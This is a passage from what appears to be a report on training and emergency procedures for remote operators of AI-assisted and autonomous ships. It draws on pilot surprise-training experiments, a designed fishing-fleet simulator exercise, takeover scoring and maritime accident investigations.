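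The two-part training would suit AI navigation systems. Generic training could cover how trackers lose small boats, why a planner may produce an odd course and how supervisors come to trust the system too much. Familiarisation would then cover the limits and controls of the system on a particular ship. It would have to be repeated more often than for ECDIS, because an update to machine-learning software can change what the system detects while the screen looks the same. The Ovit case is also a reason to test officers on the actual equipment rather than rely on a course certificate.

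### AI assistance on a crewed bridge

The MASS Code's training provisions do not normally apply to a crewed ship whose software only gives advice. STCW requires deck officers to be competent with radar, automatic radar plotting and ECDIS, but it sets no separate competence requirement for software that identifies vessels in camera images or recommends a turn.

Companies still have a general duty under STCW and the ISM Code to familiarise officers with the equipment they will use, including AI navigation software. Neither sets a number of hours or a test for this familiarisation. An officer could join a ship in the afternoon, receive a half-hour demonstration from the departing officer and rely on the software that night. Whether the demonstration was enough might become clear only after an accident.

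There is a fair argument against adding another compulsory course. Products differ widely and change quickly, so a syllabus could be out of date by the time governments agreed on it. Seafarers' training is also already growing. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* records that, during the STCW review, the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, warned against underestimating the combined effect of new competences on seafarers. Software that only highlights vessels on a screen hardly justifies a week-long course.

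Experience with ECDIS casts doubt on the present assumption that software needs little special training as long as an officer makes the final decision. ECDIS does not steer the ship by itself either, yet officers who misunderstood it ran ships aground. An officer who trusts an incomplete traffic picture can make the same kind of mistake. Adding the common weaknesses of AI navigation systems to existing radar and ECDIS courses would cost much less than creating a new certificate. Companies could also give officers a short practical test on the ship's own system and repeat it after major updates.

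### Whether remote operators need sea experience

The strongest reason to require time at sea is that remote operators have to judge things the screen does not show. Someone who has worked on a ship's bridge in rising wind knows how a loaded ship rolls when it turns across the waves. They have probably also seen fishing boats turn without warning and know what a crew can do during a fire. Someone who has never worked as a seaman will find it hard to fulfil COLREG's duty to take the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen".

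Others see sea service as a slow and indirect way to learn a desk job. Trainee officers spend much of it on cargo, maintenance and lifeboats, which a remote navigator may never deal with. They also learn nothing about working with delayed camera images or supervising several ships on screens. In the Norwegian simulator experiment, gamers did as well as navigators, but the events were short, so seafaring knowledge had little chance to affect the results.

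Requiring the usual certificate also excludes people for reasons unrelated to a desk job. STCW candidates must meet medical standards meant for work aboard ship. A person who uses a wheelchair could supervise the example ship from shore but would probably not meet those standards. In one entry on its list of gaps, IMO describes this rule as a possible "unnecessary administrative burden" and suggests dropping medical fitness as a condition for issuing a certificate. IMO did not write the entry with remote operators in mind, but the change could open the job to more people.

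IMO delegates are also debating how far simulators can replace sea service for ship officers. At the training sub-committee's session in February 2026, some stressed that experience at sea develops judgement and leadership. Others pointed out that simulators can expose trainees to more types of ship and more emergencies, and can help where training places aboard ships are scarce. According to IMO, India objected that the evidence was not yet robust enough to change the rule.

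The sub-committee provisionally agreed to let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea service required for an officer's first certificate, though this remains a proposal. More than 37 flag states supported it, according to the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026). The sub-committee also postponed a Russian proposal to amend the standards for simulators themselves, because those standards belong to a later stage of the review. Delegates are therefore deciding how much sea time simulators may replace before they have revised the standards simulators must meet.

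The change would ease the shortage of training places only slightly. A trainee berth occupied all year provides 12 months of sea service, enough for one future officer under the present rule. If each trainee needed nine months, over three years the same berth could serve four trainees instead of three.

Ships with nobody aboard have no trainee berths. Suppose a centre employs 20 qualified operators who stay for ten years on average. It has to replace two a year, and if all its ships are uncrewed, the replacements have to train on other companies' ships. This works while crewed ships are common, but if uncrewed ships spread widely, every centre would be recruiting from a shrinking group of officers. Countries that supply many of the world's seafarers have a particular stake in this. In May, some delegations asked IMO to assess the effects on training and certification carefully.

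Paragraph 14.5.1 of the MASS Code allows administrations to count experience at a remote operations centre as sea service when an operator renews a certificate, but the Code makes no such allowance for earning one. An operator could therefore work ashore for 15 years and still hold a valid master's certificate. Chapter 14 does not restrict such a certificate to work ashore, so its holder might then be able to take command of a conventional ship. An administration could prevent this by limiting the renewed certificate to remote operation until the holder had completed a refresher period aboard.

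Companies could also rotate people between ship and shore. An officer might spend four months a year on a crewed ship on the same coast and the rest of the working year at the centre. This would keep practical skills fresh and teach the officer how the local fishing fleet behaves, but the company would need its own crewed ships or an agreement with a company that has them.

Requiring sea experience is easiest to justify for the master and for anyone who may have to take over collision avoidance, because their decisions depend most on seamanship. The case is weaker for someone who only monitors machinery alarms or the satellite link and calls a qualified colleague when something goes wrong. The Code nevertheless sets the STCW minimum for remote operators "at any level of responsibility". An administration that wanted to admit people without sea service could start them in these supporting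 jobs and compare their performance with that of former seafarers before letting them keep a navigational watch.

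## Training people for situations nobody has listed

A fully qualified remote operator may have practised only the emergencies in the company's plans. Under IMO's MASS Code, the company prepares contingency plans for "all expected emergency conditions", and drills usually follow those plans. The example ship's operators would rehearse losing the satellite link, fighting an engine-room fire and sailing with a failed radar. In each drill, an alarm identifies the problem and the operators carry out the response. These drills prepare them poorly for a fishing fleet that the software has not detected, because no alarm would prompt them to act.

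Training for surprise therefore has to include noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. Most of the evidence on how to teach this comes from airline pilots.

### Experiments with airline pilots

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. But when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, they often struggled or made critical errors. They knew the right responses but had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven blamed predictable drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms.

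A later experiment in the Netherlands tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots. Two groups of ten practised flying a small twin-engined aircraft with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. One group knew in advance what would fail and kept repeating the same runs. The first time the other group met each problem, they knew only that something would fail. The timing, the wind and the side of the failure also kept changing for them. Both groups flew 14 runs, which took about half an hour.

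All the pilots then flew a surprise test in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later became weak. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had repeated the same runs. Four pilots in the second group lost control. The varied group had taken longer to identify the failures during practice, so a company that compared the two methods by that measure would have chosen the one that prepared pilots less well for the surprise test.

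The benefit did not clearly extend to an unrelated problem. In another test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised, and the groups did not differ significantly. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The surprise tests also came soon after the practice, so they don't show how long the advantage lasts.

Varied practice seems to help people apply a principle they have learned to a new combination of events, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at handling surprises in general. For example, operators who practise handling several ways the tracker can lose small boats may cope better when it misses a floating container, but probably won't cope better with a leak in the cargo hold.

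### Which skills fade

Bainbridge's warning that unused manual skills decay covers only part of the problem. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly with different amounts of automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised flying without automation. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the test route without a significant error.

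The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have announced them.

| Hidden fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
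| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed something odd, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may have covered only a few familiar failures.

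Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights also had more trouble resolving the airspeed fault. The correlation was strong (0.76), but it comes from 16 people and does not show that mind-wandering caused the difficulty. The result fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation is doing rather than leaving it to run.

In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Their handling skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

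These results apply to people who once mastered the skills. An operator who has handled a ship for ten years has more to retain than one who moved ashore soon after qualifying. There are already signs of the same change in role at sea. In interviews for *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, navigators on the ships Korsvika and Vikhammer described moving from hands-on navigation to a backup role after automatic systems arrived. Some let an automatic system dock the 1,400-ton Korsvika. The interviews did not measure whether the navigators' skills had faded, but navigators who leave docking to the system get less practice at it.

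### A silent compass fault on a ship's bridge

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes the closest maritime counterpart, an experiment at Newcastle University in which sixty navigators each kept a 30-minute watch alone in a bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least 12 months at sea. The autopilot steered, the participants had paperwork to fill in, and routine alarms sounded every five minutes.

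After 12 and a half minutes, the gyrocompass guiding the autopilot began to drift, and the ship turned slowly to port at one degree per minute. The display still showed the intended heading of 270 degrees. A second gyrocompass and the electronic chart both showed the true heading, so anyone who compared them with the display could find the fault. At 25 minutes, an alarm warned that the ship had strayed too far from its planned track.

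Only 18 of the 60 recognised the fault, nine before the alarm and nine after it. The other 42 still had not recognised it when the exercise ended, five minutes after the alarm sounded. They may have learned from the routine alarms to acknowledge an alarm without investigating it.

Before the exercise, half the participants watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, complacency and people's tendency to trust automation too much. The others watched one about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. The first group was better at recognising and diagnosing the fault, and their workload was no higher. The result is striking for five minutes of teaching, but a warning about complacency just before the test may simply have put them on guard. The experiment did not show whether the effect would last until a later watch.

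### What carries over from aircraft to ships

The Newcastle result suggests that navigators share pilots' weakness, since most missed a fault they would have seen by glancing at another instrument. Varied practice should therefore be worth trying at sea, although nobody has yet repeated the Dutch experiment with remote operators. The differences between the two jobs affect how a company should design the exercises.

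Aviation researchers distinguish startle, a reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening, from surprise, which comes from something unfamiliar or hard to explain. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* tested pilots with both kinds of event. A remote operator is less likely to face a violent jolt than a traffic picture that slowly stops making sense, so the exercises should concentrate on surprise.

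Simulators can reproduce a remote operator's working conditions more closely than an aircraft pilot's. Some pilots interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* considered simulators better at reproducing visual illusions than bodily sensations. A remote operator works from screens and feels no motion, so an exercise at the normal desk can look almost exactly like a real watch. For a crew aboard, the same exercise would leave out the ship's roll, the engine's vibration and the view from the bridge wing.

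Airlines can also share scenarios because many of them fly the same aircraft type. The example ship may have its own combination of hull, sensors and software, and a generic ship simulator would not reproduce what its tracker misses. The company would have to pay for a model of its own system or ask the supplier for one.

### Building an exercise

A useful exercise has to hide the problem without making it impossible to find. The company could build one in these steps:

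1. Choose a condition that lies outside the ship's envelope, or one that is dangerous but triggers no alert.
2. Add a partial fault that removes some of the evidence but not all of it.
3. Leave every status indicator normal, and let the software continue to steer smoothly.
4. Place several cues that a careful operator could find, and record when each appears.
5. Hide the timing by starting the problem after a quiet period of unpredictable length.
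6. Run other sessions in which something looks odd but the software is right.
7. Replay the recording afterwards and discuss each cue the operator missed.

Step 6 prevents trainees from learning that every exercise ends in a takeover. An operator who has practised only with failing software might respond to the first odd echo by taking over from software that is working properly. Training that teaches a habit harmful in real service is called negative transfer. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, studied it in aviation, using stall-recovery exercises that continued past the alarms.

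In the debriefing, the instructor should find out why the operator missed each cue. Someone who never opened the radar picture needs a better routine for checking the displays. Someone who saw the echoes and dismissed them as waves needs to learn to tell them apart. If the cue was on a page that takes four clicks to reach, the display needs to change.

Christensen and colleagues used a similar approach in a small trial of their hazard-detection system. Five people supervised simulated ferries from shore without knowing that the hazard would be a diver's flag on a buoy. They described their thoughts aloud while they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards with the display still visible. Talking aloud shows when a doubt first arises, but it may also keep people more alert than they would be on a silent night watch. In a scored exercise, it may be better to ask people for their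 thoughts during the replay instead.

### The fishing fleet, minute by minute

This exercise returns to the twenty unlit boats and their nets. The example ship is approaching them at 12 knots on a calm night. The company's night-time ban on autonomous navigation in known fishing grounds does not apply, because the fleet is 2 miles outside them. The operator is also supervising one other ship.

The partial fault is in the thermal camera, which detects heat instead of light. Salt on its window has cut the range at which it can show a small boat from 2 miles to half a mile. The camera's self-test checks only that a picture arrives, so the indicator stays green. These ranges are assumed, and a company would use measured ones.

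The clock starts after a quiet period of between 20 and 90 minutes, which the instructor draws at random.

| Minute | Distance to the fleet | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 miles | All systems show normal operation |
| 5 | 5 miles | A small cargo ship passes 2 miles away. Radar and AIS show it, but the thermal picture is empty |
| 10 | 4 miles | The tracker lists five boats, all barely moving. The traffic limit is twelve |
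| 12 | 3.6 miles | The unprocessed radar picture shows other faint echoes that stay in the same places |
| 15 | 3 miles | The other ship raises a minor engine alert that takes two minutes to deal with |
| 18 | 2.4 miles | The software turns 5 degrees to pass between two of the boats it is tracking |
| 20 | 2 miles | A clean thermal camera would now show the nearest boats, but the picture stays empty |
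| 22 | 1.6 miles | A fisherman waves a torch, which the ordinary camera shows for three seconds |
| 25 | 1 mile | Last chance to turn away with a reasonable margin |
| 27.5 | 0.5 miles | The first boats appear in the thermal picture |
| 30 | 0 | The ship reaches the nets and the exercise ends |

An operator who connects two or three of these cues has good reason to slow down and look more closely before the software turns towards the gap, even though each cue has an innocent explanation. The cargo ship might be in the camera's blind spot, and faint echoes are often waves. But echoes from waves tend to come and go, while these persist, and five boats that hardly move at night may well have their nets out.

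An operator who first suspects a problem when the torch appears has three minutes before the last safe turn. That leaves almost no margin, because the time budget for the earlier head-on encounter allowed 170 seconds for noticing, understanding and deciding. An operator who waits for the thermal picture is too late to make the planned turn.

The instructor should also have ready a harmless version of the same scene. The tracker again lists five slow boats, but this time they are the only ones there. The faint echoes come and go as waves do, and the thermal camera shows the passing cargo ship clearly. The operator should check the radar and the camera and then leave the software in control, because its course through the gap is safe.

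Operators will recognise the fleet exercise once they have played it, so the next version could replace the boats with a drifting timber load, or the salt-covered camera with a misaligned radar. The cause could also be a cyberattack rather than a loss of range. *Developing HumanAutonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* recommends acting out cyber incidents in simulators, since people can hardly train during a real one. If an attacker quietly falsified the ship's position, operators would again need to compare independent sources.

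### Scoring

Ramidi proposes judging operators by how good their decisions are, when they intervene and how well they recover, rather than by whether they remember a procedure. For the fishing exercise, the company could record five measures. The last column shows results for an invented operator.

| Measure | How to record it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first doubt | From the first cue to the first check or question about it | 8 minutes (minute 13) |
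| Time to takeover | From first doubt to taking control | 6 minutes (minute 19) |
| Closest distance | To any boat or net, including those the software missed | Just under 2 miles |
| Quality of the decision | Experienced navigators grade the manoeuvre independently | Good |
| Correct reports | Whether the operator told the master about the boats, the nets and the camera | Two of three |

The operator took control 2.2 miles from the fleet and needed about another quarter of a mile to turn away. The operator never discovered the camera fault, so on a real voyage the ship would have continued towards the next hazard with the same salt on the window. A score based only on distance would have looked excellent and hidden the missed fault.

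The Newcastle researchers guarded against a similar mistake. A participant might correct the ship's heading by accident without understanding the fault, so the researchers asked each participant afterwards about speed, heading, traffic, alarms and faults, and scored the answers out of nine. A company could ask its operators similar questions before they watch the replay and see the answers.

Instructors should also score unnecessary takeovers. An operator who is steering one ship by hand has less attention for the others they supervise, and cancelling a sound manoeuvre halfway can confuse the crews of nearby vessels. In a Norwegian simulator experiment, seven navigators each supervised an autonomous container ship in eight traffic situations. One navigator took over in seven situations and another in only two. In one situation, five of the seven navigators took over although experts had judged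 it unnecessary.

Two rates describe this behaviour:

- hit rate = necessary takeovers made ÷ scenarios that needed one
- false takeover rate = unnecessary takeovers ÷ scenarios that needed none

Two hypothetical operators each complete twelve scenarios, six of which need a takeover. The first takes control in all six dangerous scenarios and five of the six harmless ones, which gives a perfect hit rate but a false takeover rate of 83%. The second takes control in five dangerous scenarios and one harmless one. If the example ship's software changed course 20 times a day and both operators behaved on real watches as they did in the scenarios, the first would interrupt about 17 of those manoeuvres and the second about three, but the second might miss a real danger such as a fishing fleet.

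Missing a real danger is usually the worse error, so the company should give it more weight and settle the weights before anyone takes the test. Twelve scenarios are too few to rank operators precisely, so the scores are more useful for choosing what each person practises next than for deciding who keeps the job. If an administration wants to use them for certification, it needs agreed scenarios and examiners from outside the company. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) also favours evidence of performance over course attendance, and recommends testing operators with poor sensor data, delayed communications, several ships and emergency handovers.

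### Drills with ship and shore together

When a crew is aboard, some of the evidence is on the ship and some is ashore, so a joint exercise should deliberately split the cues between the crew and the remote operator. In a harbour version of the fishing exercise, a deckhand might see a torch to starboard while the remote operator sees faint echoes on the radar. Neither cue is convincing alone, so the drill tests whether the deckhand reports the light and whether the report reaches the operator and the master in time.

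The instructors can then make the conversation harder by delaying the voice link or cutting it mid-sentence. They should record when each person first learned a relevant fact and when the others heard it. If the deckhand saw the torch at minute 22 but the operator didn't hear about it until minute 26, it was already too late to turn safely, and more radar training would not fix that delay.

Such a drill is safest with a simulator at each end. The company can also use the real ship in open water with an artificial traffic picture, if an observer aboard knows the plan, watches the real traffic and can stop the exercise at once. The observer should tell the coastal traffic service about the drill beforehand, so nobody mistakes an exercise message for a distress call.

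Harbour crews that change from port to port cannot all attend a long joint exercise. A ten-minute radio drill before departure would at least let the crew and the operator practise reporting something odd and agree on who will act.

### How often to repeat the training

The MASS Code sets no interval for joint drills, so the company has to choose how often to practise. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months without practice is too long for the skills that matter most here. Aviation rules already set different limits for different skills. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots may go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight alone, but only six months for the more mentally demanding task of flying by instruments.

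A surprise exercise every three months would be a reasonable starting point. SOLAS sets the same interval for emergency steering drills, although no maritime experiment has shown that it is the right one. The date should vary within each quarter so that operators cannot predict it. The company should add an exercise when a software update changes what the system detects, and anyone who did badly in the last exercise should have the next one sooner.

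This need not be expensive. If each session takes two hours including the debriefing, a centre with 20 operators would need 160 hours of their time a year, about a month's work for one person, plus the instructor's time. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary computer-based simulators can help maintain mental skills, so operators could do most sessions at a spare desk.

Operators can also practise during quiet watches. Before looking at the software's plan for an approaching ship, they can estimate the closest point of approach and decide what they would do. Comparing their answer with the software's takes a minute and keeps them following the traffic. Steering by hand now and then is also worthwhile, but the pilot experiments suggest that handling skills fade least.

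### Hazards missing from the simulator

A simulator can present only what its makers put in it. If the supplier of the navigation software also builds the simulator, the same people may have overlooked the same hazard in both. If every boat in the simulator's library carries lights, it cannot show a fleet of unlit fishing boats. Some simulators also give the software a finished list of objects instead of raw radar and camera data. The exercise then doesn't test whether the tracker would lose a boat, and the instructor has to decide in advance which boats it will miss.

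Real recordings can supply situations that no designer thought of. The eight situations in the Norwegian experiment were selected from 1,010 actual ferry crossings. The example ship's company could store raw sensor data from its own route and replay the unusual moments, including those when nothing went wrong. But a recording contains only what the sensors picked up. If the radar received no echo from a boat, someone has to add the boat afterwards.

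The company should therefore ask people outside the design team to write some of the scenarios. A local fisherman, a harbour pilot and a tug master would each know of situations that the software engineers have never seen. Companies on the same coast could exchange scenarios and reports of near misses, so that operators do not train only on their own employer's idea of what can go wrong. The scenario writers should keep new scenarios secret from the operators and, until the first run, from the software's designers.

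A training scenario written by an outsider may reveal a weakness in the software as well as in the operator. If the ship's own tracking software discards fifteen boats in the simulator, it could do the same at sea that night, so the company should restrict the ship's operation before it schedules more training.

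## Taking control when the system meets something unexpected

A trained operator still needs a procedure to follow when something unexpected happens. IMO's MASS Code leaves that procedure to the company, but it describes the equipment the operator needs at each step.

| Step | What the operator does | What the equipment should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spots an alert, or something odd without one | Few alerts, ranked by urgency |
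| Check | Compares the software's picture with an independent source | Access to the software's data and analysis |
| Take control | Overrides the software and confirms that the ship responds | A simple, independent override and one indicated place of control |
| Make the ship safe | Steers by hand, orders a fallback state or activates the contingency plan | Tested fallback states, remote anchoring and towing gear |
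| Tell others | Warns the master, nearby ships and the coastal traffic service | Radio contact through the ship |
| Return control | Finds the cause before the software resumes | Logs and a tested way back to normal operation |

If a collision is only a minute away, the operator has to turn or slow down at once and look for the cause afterwards.

Three accidents show how these steps can fail. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that satellite positioning had stopped. In 2017 the crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which control station was steering. In 2024 the crew of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui mistook an engaged autopilot for a thruster fault. None of these accidents involved AI, but each crew misunderstood what its control system was doing.

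Accidents on AI-navigated ships would be better evidence, but the official record for cargo ships is bound to be thin because few have been in service for long. Genbu has sailed as an autonomous vessel only since 30 January 2026. Investigations are also slow. The report on the Royal Majesty came out almost 22 months after the accident, and at that pace a report on an accident during Genbu's first week would appear in late 2027. Small uncrewed craft have a longer history, but they handle very differently from a container ship.

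### Noticing the problem

Under chapter 13 of the Code, one situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Its sound should lead the operator to the right display, so an alarm about a dangerous vessel should appear at the desk that handles collision avoidance. If someone acknowledges an alert at one desk, the other relevant desks should show the acknowledgement.

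The software should also raise an alert when the ship needs to enter a fallback state, enters one, or cannot enter one. The last alert is the most urgent because the ship has left its operational envelope and the prepared response has failed. The company should give that alert a distinct sound and link it directly to the contingency plan.

These provisions work only if the equipment detects the failure. The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came apart about 52 minutes after departure.

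The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The only audible warning was a series of chirps lasting one second. The receiver also displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer usually sat. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm.

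The autopilot did not detect the change. The receiver kept sending estimated positions but marked them as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions, so they did not program the autopilot to read the mark, and it went on steering by the estimates.

The officers had also come to rely on the wrong alarm. Earlier interruptions to GPS had usually set off a loud position alarm on the autopilot, so they had no reason to suspect the receiver when that alarm stayed silent. The NTSB describes this as treating a backup warning as the primary one. A remote operator could make the same mistake by taking an absence of alerts as evidence that the software detects everything.

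A company can look for such gaps by causing failures on purpose. While the example ship is in port, a technician could unplug the GPS antenna, cover a camera and disconnect the radar, one at a time, while a remote operator records which alerts reach the desk. The test takes an afternoon and would probably have exposed the fault on the Royal Majesty.

### Checking an independent source

The position alarm on the Royal Majesty compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed measurements, so they matched even as the ship drifted away from both.

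The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from radio stations on land. The ship drifted off course by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. The navigator expected the two receivers to agree within about 500 metres near the American coast, so comparing them would have revealed the problem long before the ship reached shallow water.

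The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. That evening the crew missed several more signs that the ship was off course.

| Time on 10 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:45 | The chief officer sees a radar echo where he expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It is probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes |
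| 19:20 | The ship passes the buoy, but glare from the sun prevents him from identifying it by eye |
| 20:00 | The second officer takes over the watch. The chief officer does not explain how he identified the buoy |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer takes no action |
| 21:45 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy, although he has not |
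| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. The second officer again takes no action |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves unexpectedly, and the second officer switches to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers believed it was |

The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and would not normally be visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer later explained that he had reported seeing the buoy, although he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on its route and the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy.

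The second officer had manual control for about five minutes before the grounding, enough time for the ship to travel more than a mile. He could not use that time well because he did not know where the danger was. He had been using a six-mile radar range. When the master reached the bridge, he switched on the second radar, set it to a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The master ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

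The depth sounder was another independent check. Its alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero. The NTSB estimated that at the normal setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Under the Code, operators should be able to see the navigation software's information and analysis and check its output at any time. Neither provision guarantees a source that the software doesn't also use. For the example ship, the company could list one for each common doubt:

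- **Position:** radar distance to a charted headland, or the measured depth compared with the chart.
- **Traffic:** the unprocessed radar picture, or a call to the coastal traffic service.
- **Heading:** a second compass.
- **Steering:** the measured rudder angle and the rate at which the ship is turning.

The operator should know whether two sources that agree share an input. If sources disagree, the operator should act without waiting to find out which is right. For example, if the chart shows 40 metres of water and the depth sounder shows 15, the ship should slow down or turn towards water known to be deep while someone looks for the cause.

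Training on the Royal Majesty had not prepared the officers for this. The second officer had learned the system during three weeks on the job, with no classroom course, simulator training, checklist or test. Neither he nor the other officers had served before on a ship with an integrated bridge system, which combines navigation displays and controls at shared workstations. The manufacturer sold courses, but the cruise line hadn't bought any and no international rule required it to. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB (1997) listed inadequate international training standards among the contributing factors.

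The board recommended regular formal training for the officers. It also recommended changes to equipment, which help even an officer who has forgotten the training. Alarms would continue until someone silenced them, and integrated bridge systems would compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they differed. By the time the report came out, the autopilot's manufacturer had updated how its systems read position data and taken steps to prevent the systems from being used with receivers that could switch to dead reckoning.

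### Taking control

Under section 16.5 of the Code, people should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control the ship's navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. A button on the navigation software's own screen would not be independent because it could freeze along with the software, but a separate switch with its own connection to the steering and engine controls would still work.

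A remote operator's override needs that independence aboard the ship as well as ashore. If its signal passes through the ship's navigation computer, a failure of that computer disables the override, even if the switch ashore is separate. The signal also needs a working link, so a remote override can never be as dependable as a lever on the bridge. The Code also calls for another way to operate the ship safely if the navigation system fails.

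After pressing the override, the operator should check that it worked. On the example ship, the operator could announce "I have control", look at the control indicator and order ten degrees of rudder toward the intended turn. SOLAS requires steering gear that can swing the rudder through 65 degrees in 28 seconds, so ten degrees should take about four seconds, plus the delay on the link. If the rudder has not moved after ten seconds, the operator should suspect that another desk or the software still has control.

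Paragraph 18.2.5 of the Code, on transfers, calls for displays that show which location has control. The USS John S. McCain collision shows that a crew can misunderstand such a display.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in a traffic lane of the Singapore Strait. At about 05:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a sailor at the next station to take over the speed controls. During the change, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to that station too. At about 05:21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the steering gear still worked.

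The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the sailor at first reduced power only on the port side. The difference in thrust pushed the destroyer further to port, across the tanker's path, and the ships collided at about 05:24. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

In 2019 the safety board that had investigated the Royal Majesty concluded that poor navy oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Some of the sailors on the bridge were temporarily assigned from a ship with different controls. The crew was also using a backup steering mode that let sailors at one station take over steering without agreement from those at the other. The navy later decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on destroyers of this type with physical ones.

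The McCain would have complied with a rule that only one station can steer at a time, because one station always had the steering, but the crew didn't know which one. A remote operations centre should therefore show at every desk, in large letters, which station controls the steering and which controls the engines. To transfer control, one person should have to request it and the other accept. In an emergency, the person taking control should be able to do so at once, and everyone else should get an alert.

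The crew of the Manawanui thought they had control of the ship when the autopilot was still steering. The ship was surveying a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu on 5 October 2024 when it failed to respond to their attempts to change course. They thought thruster control had failed, but the autopilot was still engaged and kept the ship heading towards land. It ran aground that evening. All 75 people aboard got off safely, and the ship caught fire and sank by the next morning.

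A military court of inquiry attributed the grounding to a series of human errors, mainly that nobody disengaged the autopilot. The crew should have checked whether it was off as part of the response to a loss of thruster control. The court also found shortcomings in training and preparation, and the head of the navy promised that the navy would learn from the accident.

When a ship does not respond to the controls, the operator should first check whether the software is still engaged. If the override released the rudder but left the software controlling engine speed, an operator who tried to slow down might conclude that the engine had failed. The supplier can reduce this risk by having the override disconnect every function that affects the ship's movement. If some functions stay automatic, the display should show which ones.

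### Making the ship safe

Once in control, the operator has to choose between manual steering, a fallback state and the contingency plan. Manual steering is the best choice if the link and controls work and the operator knows which way is safe. In the fishing exercise, the operator can see clear water to one side of the boats and steer around them.

A fallback state is better when the operator does not understand the situation well enough to choose a course, or when a condition such as fog has taken the ship outside its envelope. The company has already tested the response, so the operator does not have to invent one. But the fishing fleet does not breach any programmed limit, so the software will not enter a fallback state by itself, and the operator needs a way to order one.

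Øie and colleagues recommend an emergency button that puts every ship a centre supervises into a "minimum risk condition", which is roughly what the Code calls a fallback state. They also suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically trigger the same response on the others. This makes sense if the centre loses power and nobody can supervise any of the ships. But if one ship has an engine-room fire, the automatic response could stop four unaffected ships in places where stopping is dangerous. A button for each ship, plus a protected one for the whole fleet, would give the operator better options.

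If the example ship's rudder jams close to the coast, the ship cannot steer to a waiting area or hold a course, so the operator activates the contingency plan. Under the Code, people should start from the company's predefined plan and adjust it as needed. The plan might be to drop the anchor, call a tug and warn other ships, but the operator would have to skip that first step if a gas pipeline lay beneath the ship.

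### Where stopping is dangerous

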